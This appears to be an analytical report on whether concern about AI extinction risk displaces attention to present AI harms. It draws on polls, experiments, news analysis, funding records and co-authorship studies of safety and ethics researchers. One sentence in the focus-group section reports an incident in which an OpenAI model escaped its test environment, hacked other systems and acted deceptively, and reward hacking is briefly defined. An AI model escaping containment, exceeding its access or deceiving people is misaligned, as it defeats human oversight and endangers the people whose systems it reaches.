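### Agreeing with a worry and ranking it first

A large share of the public agrees that AI might end humanity, but few people treat it as their main worry about AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18 per cent were very concerned about the end of the human race. Here are the figures for some of the other dangers it covered:

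| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% |
| End of the human race | 18% |

Bias, the subject most closely associated with the AI ethics community, came last among the 15 dangers in YouGov's main list. Extinction was not on that list, but it ranks well below bias with the public. Most Americans, like most AI researchers, have a bigger worry than bias or extinction.

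Two polls from April 2023 show how much the level of concern about AI depends on the question asked. YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all. Rethink Priorities also found that only four per cent considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. About nine per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within 50 years.

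Part of the difference comes from the phrase "how concerned are you about the possibility". Respondents may take it to ask how much the danger troubles them, given how likely they think it is, or how bad the outcome would be. Almost everyone would call human extinction very bad, so on the second reading someone who puts the chance at one in a million could honestly answer "very concerned". YouGov's 45 per cent is therefore better read as the share who will express concern when asked than as the share who expect a catastrophe or often think about one.

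The September alarm made the idea of extinction more familiar, but it did not become the public's top concern about AI. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, while 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent of many jobs being lost and 54 per cent of greater economic inequality. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. In a mid-September poll by CBS News and YouGov, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

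Misuse doesn't belong clearly to either side of the supposed split between existential risk and present harms, as the AI researchers' answers about malicious use showed. Some of the 52 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll may therefore have had an existential risk in mind.

When pollsters ask what the government should do, the gap between the two kinds of worry nearly disappears. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found in October that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). With shares that high, at least six in ten must have rated both as highly important, though the question did not require anyone to choose between the two aims.

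One of the people interviewed for that article, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his first concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. A pollster could count him as worried about job losses or about human extinction, depending on the question.

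Concern about AI had also become an election issue by the autumn. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The question did not ask voters to weigh AI against the cost of living or health care, so the result is weaker evidence of salience than it appears. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing another poll of voters in a conversation hosted by the magazine The Argument, said he worried that only a crisis would make the issue salient. Support for guardrails also does not show which danger a voter has in mind. Almost as many voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community, which Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy attributed to immediate concerns about the environment, noise and energy use.

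## Experiments on whether one worry displaces the other

The distraction argument depends on one worry reducing the other. Polls can show that many people hold both worries, but they can't show whether raising one lowers the other.

### The argument at its strongest

The argument is that public attention is limited and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislature sits for a limited number of days. If the most famous people in AI direct that attention to a danger that may never happen, a tenant turned down for a flat by a faulty algorithm will wait longer for a remedy. This could be true even if extinction is possible and the people who warn of it are sincere.

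Some critics add that companies benefit from the delay. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects several versions of this charge. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that technology companies use talk of existential risk to look concerned about safety and so reduce the pressure to fix the harms they already cause. Timnit Gebru sees such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

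Others worry more about who sets the agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar argument about poorer countries, citing misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although the committee responsible would not rule out catastrophe.

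Some of these critics mean displacement in people's thoughts, while others mean displacement in the news, in funding or in law. A person may worry about bias as much as ever even if her government spends its whole AI budget on preventing rogue systems. So far, researchers seem to have run experiments only on displacement in people's thoughts.

### What a critic has to show

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument from explicit premises. On their reading, it holds that talk of existential risk has four effects:

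- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation;
- it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. Funding for generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, so the effect on investment exists. But the release of ChatGPT explains the growth more simply than warnings of extinction do, and the extra money could also pay for work on present problems. Similarly, executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down.

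They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might put its effort into cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

These are the right questions, but the answers rely mostly on individual examples, and a critic needs only one of the four effects to be real. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

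### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on whether one worry displaces the other in people's minds comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

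Each study had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: existential risk from AI, present harms, or AI's benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three ratings to test the distraction argument: how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

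The warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the warnings should also have lowered ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
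| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by luck, and the adjusted P values account for this.

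Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though only one of the six remains significant after the adjustment. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, is the only result in the table that could support the argument, and it narrowly misses significance.

Study 3 did not reproduce that result. Judging by the P value, its margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The two studies' results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences in design may have contributed. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of the statements.

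Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. The result on likelihood was partly guaranteed, because the question covered only the next ten years and bias and misinformation already exist. People rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally. Perhaps many of them gave any serious harm a high score, leaving little room on the scale for anything worse.

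### What five headlines cannot show

Ratings measure distraction imperfectly. Someone who has just read about extinction from AI may still rate biased hiring software as a likely and serious harm, but think about it less often or give their next donation to a different charity.

Comparing readers with a control group that read nothing also leaves out part of the argument. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about facial recognition, so readers miss what they would have learned from it. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms would measure that loss. Hoes and Gilardi have released their data, so anyone can make this comparison. The same data could test the opposite fear, common in AI safety, that worry about present harms crowds out worry about extinction.

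In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and had them pick the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

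A message that people find so unpersuasive seems unlikely to displace their worry about jobs. However, the test came 11 months before the alarm of September 2026, and it measured which messages appealed to people, not how one worry changed when another grew. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk and favours campaigning on everyday concerns.

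Longer exposure might have stronger effects than five headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The data were about seven times as likely if those views had stayed the same as if they had changed.

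The experiment also bears on the charge that talk of rogue machines helps companies escape blame. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for harms in short scenarios. The developer's average rank hardly changed, although the evidence for this was weaker, at about three to one. The experiment is not a clean test of distraction, because the excerpts covered social harms as well as catastrophe, and the questions about work asked what AI would be able to do and whom people would prefer, not how worried they were about jobs.

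At the Harvard talk in March 2026, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. Repeated warnings may therefore change people's beliefs less each time, but the result doesn't show what happens to their other worries.

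Years of coverage could also have effects that a short experiment would miss, by changing what friends discuss or which questions reporters ask. Campaigners now pay for exposure on a much larger scale than these experiments provide. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on existential risk, sponsored one YouTube video that drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Policymakers are different again, because a minister may be equally worried about two dangers and still have time for only one bill. Hoes put the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

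### Whether the two worries go together

Researchers can also look for competition by checking whether people who have one worry tend to lack the other. Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis, which groups questions by how closely people's answers move together, and found that questions about existential and present risks formed separate groups. People evidently distinguish the two kinds of risk, but the same people could still worry about both. Similarly, arithmetic and reading tests measure different skills, but children who do well in one tend to do well in the other.

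The article does not report the correlation between the two worries, though anyone could calculate it for the control group from the released data. Until someone does, the evidence is indirect. Many effective altruists rate existential risks and near-term causes equally highly, but the near-term causes they rated did not include harms from AI. Most Americans want the government both to keep AI under human control and to protect workers.

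Focus groups held in July and August 2026 provide similar evidence. In the sessions reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripted messages about AI. The most persuasive script began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to a recent incident, and only then raised catastrophe. Participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners can present the two worries together without losing their audience, but focus groups are too small to show how common that reaction is.

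### Who delivers the warning

If white men give most of the warnings about extinction, women and people of colour might discount them, and concern would then be more concentrated among white men than the arguments alone would make it. No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying the sex or race of the person giving the warning. A simple experiment would attribute the same text to different people at random, then ask readers about both extinction and present harms.

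The Engagious focus groups come closest to testing whether one worry displaces the other, but they tested how people respond to warnings about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all head AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious reports no difference between men's and women's reactions to the three.

In August, an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively, replaced the executives in the script. The new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. But both the evidence and the messenger had changed, so the comparison can't show that the executives made the earlier script less persuasive.

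American women have been more supportive than men of a pause in AI research, even though most of the famous people calling for one are men. Hearing the case from men has not obviously discouraged women from supporting a pause, though they might have been more supportive if they had heard it from other women.

### The news

Existential risk gets less news coverage than the distraction argument might suggest. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent of them, compared with 13.0 per cent for discrimination and bias, 13.6 per cent for privacy and about 25 per cent for economic harms. It appeared more often in articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in those from left-leaning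 outlets (6.8 per cent).

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, examined news coverage in six countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets focused on malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones on economic and environmental harms. Americans' impressions of the main danger may therefore depend partly on the politics of the news they read.

These figures cover only free-to-read articles in English, which an AI model sorted into categories with only moderate accuracy. They are averages over nearly three years, so they don't show what happened in the weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023. Most importantly, the share of articles about bias does not show how many there would have been without the warnings of extinction.

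Erich Grunewald tried to answer that question in 2023 using Google search data. He works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on his work for much of their case. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally, and found no detectable effect on ten of them. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with fewer for "AI ethics" and copyright.

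Grunewald called this weak evidence, because other events could have affected several of these searches at once. He also found that prominent critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster after the warnings of spring 2023 than before. Newer search data suggest that neither worry was widespread among the public before late 2025. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until reports in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots.

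### Money and careers

Grunewald also looked for signs that funders had abandoned work on present harms, and found none. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

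Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these awards may reflect decisions made before the warnings. The awards also came within a few months of the extinction statement, and no one appears to have repeated the check since. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. That spending shows displacement only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms, and many of these donors might have given it to other causes or kept it.

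The two worries may be more likely to compete for people's careers. The Inquirer reports that the same donations created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A researcher who spends five years on the control of future systems can't spend those years auditing welfare software. A test for displacement would need to establish what the people in that pipeline would have done otherwise, and there appears to be no such study.

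### Law

*Big bang, low bar*, replying to *Nature*'s editors, notes that by late 2023 existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians have not neglected present harms, and cite two American cases. President Biden's executive order of autumn 2023, since revoked, also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller, specialised models.

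Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This division is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but we can't tell from the summit's agenda whether they did.

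Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-writes AI as Normal Technology, used to accept the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the feared effect on individual opinion from the feared effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thought neither fear had come true. He thought the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

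His judgement about the coalitions and the case that Swoboda and colleagues make both draw on examples. A legislature that passed a law on deepfakes might have passed other such laws too if extinction had never come up. A better test would compare states that debated bills on catastrophic risk with similar states that did not, and count how many laws on present harms each went on to pass.

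## Co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers

Narayanan's remark that the safety and ethics coalitions were generally unwilling to work together was about lobbying. Public co-authorship records give more direct evidence about researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), the largest count, reports that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field. That figure can be much less informative than it sounds, mainly because of how Roytburg and Miller sorted authors into fields.

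### How the study sorted papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Nine of the conferences cover AI or language processing in general. The others are the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The researchers drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

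Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all the keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure safety", those that score 0 are "pure ethics", and the rest are "mixed". Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers combined.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
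| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller built their network from the 4,564 authors in the last row, linking any two who had written a paper together. They then measured homophily, the tendency to form ties with others in one's own category. Overall, 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties were within a category, compared with 73.5 per cent of ties involving a safety author and 68.2 per cent of ties involving an ethics author.

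In the table, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists, which suggests that the two camps are not closed. Some of this overlap arises because people who write more papers have more chances to match a keyword from the other list. If authors with exactly two papers chose their topics at random, about 59 per cent would have used both lists, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. The actual share is lower, which shows that researchers do specialise.

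### What happened to the mixed authors

A network with three kinds of author should have ties between mixed authors and everyone else. The published percentages leave no room for them. Suppose there are 1,000 ties, of which 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join one of each. Then

- safety: 469 / (469 + 169) = 73.5 per cent;
- ethics: 362 / (362 + 169) = 68.2 per cent;
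- overall: (469 + 362) / 1,000 = 83.1 per cent.

All three results match the published figures exactly, with no third category. The same arithmetic matches them to within a tenth of a point for a second network, which links papers instead of authors, and for every version of the two networks from which Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected members.

Dropping the mixed authors cannot be the explanation under the paper's own definitions. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so any paper they wrote together would have to be purely safety and purely ethics at once. Without the mixed authors, there could be no cross-group ties, and homophily would be 100 per cent.

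Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned mixed authors to a side, perhaps by whether their score was above or below one half. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the rule they used, but the version published in 2026 links to their code and data, so anyone can check.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent of ties as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But if the dividing line is at one half, the figure also includes ties between a pure safety author and someone whose work is 55 per cent safety, while a tie between authors whose work is 55 and 45 per cent safety counts as crossing the divide.

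### How much clustering chance would produce

In the example above, safety authors make up about 55 per cent of the ends of ties and ethics authors 45 per cent. If authors paired off regardless of field, about 51 per cent of ties (0.55² + 0.45²) would be within a field. The observed share is 83 per cent, and cross-group ties are about a third as common as random pairing would make them. Roytburg and Miller also compared their result with 1,000 networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, and with others in which they had rewired the ties. Almost none of these networks showed as much clustering.

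Neither comparison accounts for the fact that authors are labeled by their papers, including the ones they wrote together. Co-authors will therefore tend to have the same label whatever their preferences.

Suppose two authors have two papers each, one of which they wrote together, and every paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics. Authors whose papers are both on one subject get that label, and a coin toss decides for those with one of each. If the joint paper is about safety, each author has a three in four chance of the safety label, so the chance that their labels match is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. If they wrote both papers together, their labels would match every time, even though neither author prefers to work with their own side in either case.

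Shuffling the authors' labels removes this built-in agreement from the comparison networks, so the real network looks more clustered by comparison than it should. A fairer method would score each pair of co-authors only on papers they did not write together. No one appears to have published that calculation. Among the authors counted, co-authors share a label far more often than random pairs would, but 83.1 per cent probably overstates how strongly researchers favour their own field.

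### Paths between the two groups

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors, where each person in a chain has written a paper with the next. They found that 58.0 per cent of these chains passed through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people. They concluded that exchange between the fields depends on a small number of brokers.

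This is much weaker evidence of a split than the homophily result. With the "safety" and "ethics" labels randomly shuffled, 52.9 per cent of the chains still passed through the top 1 per cent. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. A few people have many co-authors, so the shortest route between almost any two researchers is likely to run through one of them.

Their evidence that the links are fragile has the same weakness. After they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of chains that passed through the top 5 per cent fell from 88.1 to 50.8 per cent. In the shuffled networks it fell from 86.4 to 47.5 per cent, a slightly larger drop.

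*What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller project by a group of social science PhD students, suggests that safety research depends on brokers too. The students mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. A few researchers with several affiliations held the network together, and many of them had moved between universities and companies. The students compared the field to a "trading zone" between institutions. They were still asking readers to check their data.

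The last of Roytburg and Miller's tests measures how many pairs of authors a short chain connects.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise the middle row, where chains of up to five steps connect 16.9 per cent of cross-group pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent expected by chance. But an ethics author is more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author, so by this measure the ethics researchers are more scattered than closed off. Cross-group pairs are the least connected of the three kinds of pair only at three steps, and by seven steps the difference between them and the average within-group pair is no longer statistically significant.

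The 21.5 per cent also looks too high. If labels are assigned at random, a cross-group pair should be as well connected as the average pair. With 55 per cent of authors in safety, the figures in the middle row average about 18.5 per cent. The average would reach 21.5 per cent only if about 83 per cent of authors were in safety. The shuffled networks may have included mixed authors, who tend to be prolific and well connected, while the real count left them out. Measured against 18.5 per cent, the shortfall would be less than two points.

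### What a safety keyword shows

Even a perfect measurement of the gap between these two groups might not capture the gap between people who fear extinction and people who don't. The safety keywords include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "testing", "validation", "explainability" and "out-of-distribution", which refers to data unlike a model's training data. An engineer who tests whether a tumour detector still works on a new brand of scanner could count as a safety author without having an opinion on superintelligence. Someone who studies deepfakes because they might destabilise a nuclear power would probably count as an ethics author.

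Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of their language model's filtering decisions, and two annotators each agreed with the model more than 90 per cent of the time. This check covered only whether a paper belonged in the collection. The sorting into safety and ethics relied on the keywords, which had produced many false positives in an earlier test (41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics).

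In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro test Roytburg and Miller's labels directly. They classified papers from many of the same conferences but defined safety more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They then matched 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's collection. The two studies agreed on 81 per cent of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but only 27 per cent of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro classified most of the remaining 73 per cent as work on the reliability of ordinary models or general machine learning.

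A narrower definition still doesn't isolate people who worry about existential risk. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 papers in their whole collection as safety, but only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Much of the work on these topics appears outside conferences.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), the review of 383 papers that Kasirzadeh summarised, drew on a wider range of journals and conferences. They searched two databases for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 candidates and sorted the papers they kept by the risks each addressed. The most common of the eight types of risk was noise and outliers (errors caused by messy or unusual data).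 The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

Some of this breadth comes from the search terms, because "robust" is a standard word in statistics and engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reduced this problem by excluding papers that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive. The review also stops at November 2023 and leaves out forums such as LessWrong.

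People who do worry about extinction have drawn the same distinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for preventing extinction, separates "safety" from "existential safety". It treats the safety problems of present-day systems as relevant to extinction only if their solutions carry over to much more powerful systems, and warns that solutions that don't carry over could create false confidence.

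### Conferences, methods and ordinary specialisation

Researchers mostly write with people they meet at conferences and in their own departments, so two fields with separate conferences would have few joint papers even if their members did not disagree. Silva and Oduro found that 97 per cent of safety papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. About a third of ethics papers appeared at three specialist ethics conferences, which published only 63 safety papers in six years.

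Their counts allow a rough estimate of how much separate conferences contribute to the clustering. If all the safety and ethics authors in their data paired off at random, about 55 per cent of pairs would be in the same field. If they paired off only with people who published at the same kind of conference, general or specialist, the share would be about 61 per cent. By this estimate, separate conferences explain some of the clustering but can't explain most of it.

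Differences in method probably matter more. Silva and Oduro report that 38 per cent of safety papers examined the inner workings of models, compared with 2 per cent of ethics papers. About 10 per cent of ethics papers studied people, compared with 1 per cent of safety papers. A researcher who traces calculations inside a language model and one who interviews people have little use for each other's skills, so they may never write a paper together even if neither disapproves of the other's priorities.

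The study does not compare safety and ethics with other pairs of specialities, though its data could provide such a comparison. Roytburg and Miller count both privacy and fairness as ethics, for example, but researchers on these two topics may also write mostly among themselves. If such pairs typically kept 80 per cent of their co-authorship ties within each group, the 83 per cent for safety and ethics would be normal for specialised research, but if they typically kept 60 per cent, the higher figure would need explaining.

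Researchers can also engage with another field without co-authoring papers with its members. For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how seriously each discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged, meaning the papers scored low on both measures. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned ethics.

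This figure also needs a comparison, since most specialised papers don't discuss the positions of a neighbouring field. The scoring was also difficult. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their scores matched the model's only moderately at first, and more closely after they read its explanations and changed some of their own scores.

Only 32 of the remaining papers were written to discredit the other side, 26 of them from ethics and six from safety, while 59 were written to bring the two fields together on a shared problem. Both kinds were about three times as likely as disengaged papers to discuss moral reasoning, including whose values an AI system should follow. Researchers in the two fields seem to work together, and to argue, mostly on questions about values. They rarely work together on technical problems such as making models resistant to attack, which none of the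 59 papers addressed.

### Whether demographics could explain the separation

None of these studies records the authors' sex, race or income, so the separation they describe is not evidence that the two groups differ demographically. But if women tend to write with women, and more women work in ethics than in safety, some of the clustering by field could conceivably be clustering by sex.

A tendency to write with people of the same gender is very unlikely to be an important cause of the divide in co-authorship. Suppose the two fields are equally large, and women make up 34 per cent of ethics authors and 18 per cent of safety authors, the shares Tint found among leading language-processing researchers on ethics topics and on other topics. If everyone paired off at random, half of all co-authorships would be within a field. If everyone paired off at random but only with people of the same gender,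 that share would rise to only about 52 per cent, far below the observed 83 per cent.

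## Interviews and field studies on how people join

Co-authorship records show who works with whom, but not how people joined either field. To find that out, researchers have interviewed people, read online forums and traced grants. They have studied AI safety this way much more closely than AI ethics.

### How AI safety found its members

AI safety began with philosophical writing about superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Roytburg and Miller recount, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned those concerns into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Computer scientists could work on such problems with the skills they already had.

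The main study of how the AI safety field grew began at Princeton in 2022. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They say these activities support one another, and that members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations spread the community's ideas.

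The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. The same interest could just as easily have led her into AI ethics if she had found a different group first.

In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said her team had started from the grants of the FTX Future Fund. This philanthropic fund was linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Many of the people the team found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. Ahmed called most of her interviewees "very earnest" and said that not all of them were effective altruists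 or longtermists. She had also met people wearing clothes with effective altruism branding who told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas.

The study starts its search with grants from the FTX fund, which supported EA and longtermist causes, so it will mostly find people with ties to EA. It will tend to miss engineers who work on ordinary reliability, although they write much of the safety literature. The study also leaves out AI ethics, so it can't show whether AI safety recruits differently from other fields. Ahmed is a critic of AI safety and a former fellow of the AI Now Institute.

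Other records show the scale of the recruiting. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to EA, told readers that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected. Kasewa, one of its advisers, reports speaking to about 1,400 people. Open Philanthropy, the best-known funder linked to EA, ran an AI fellowship to support research and build a community. The 2023 *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* awarded $225,000 to six entries on AI timelines and risk.

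People also joined through universities. In 2023 the Washington Post reported on AI safety groups at Stanford and other elite universities, and Ahmed says her team's work partly inspired the reporting. She said students founded groups that connected them to fellowships, boot camps and philanthropies, and that some went on to well-paid jobs at AI companies. A post listed in *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* reports that the share of people on a 2022 alignment course who worked on AI safety rose from 5 to 37 per cent. People who sign up for such a course are often already looking for a way into the field, so some would probably have found one without it.

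Some people came only for the money. On another podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors used FTX grants to take a semester off teaching, without looking into the fund's aims. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that carried Ahmed's paper, described the same kind of money as a funnel that pulls scientists and policy specialists into an ideology. Both accounts could be accurate, since a professor who takes a grant for the free time may still end up with new colleagues and opinions.

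### How a channel can skew a group

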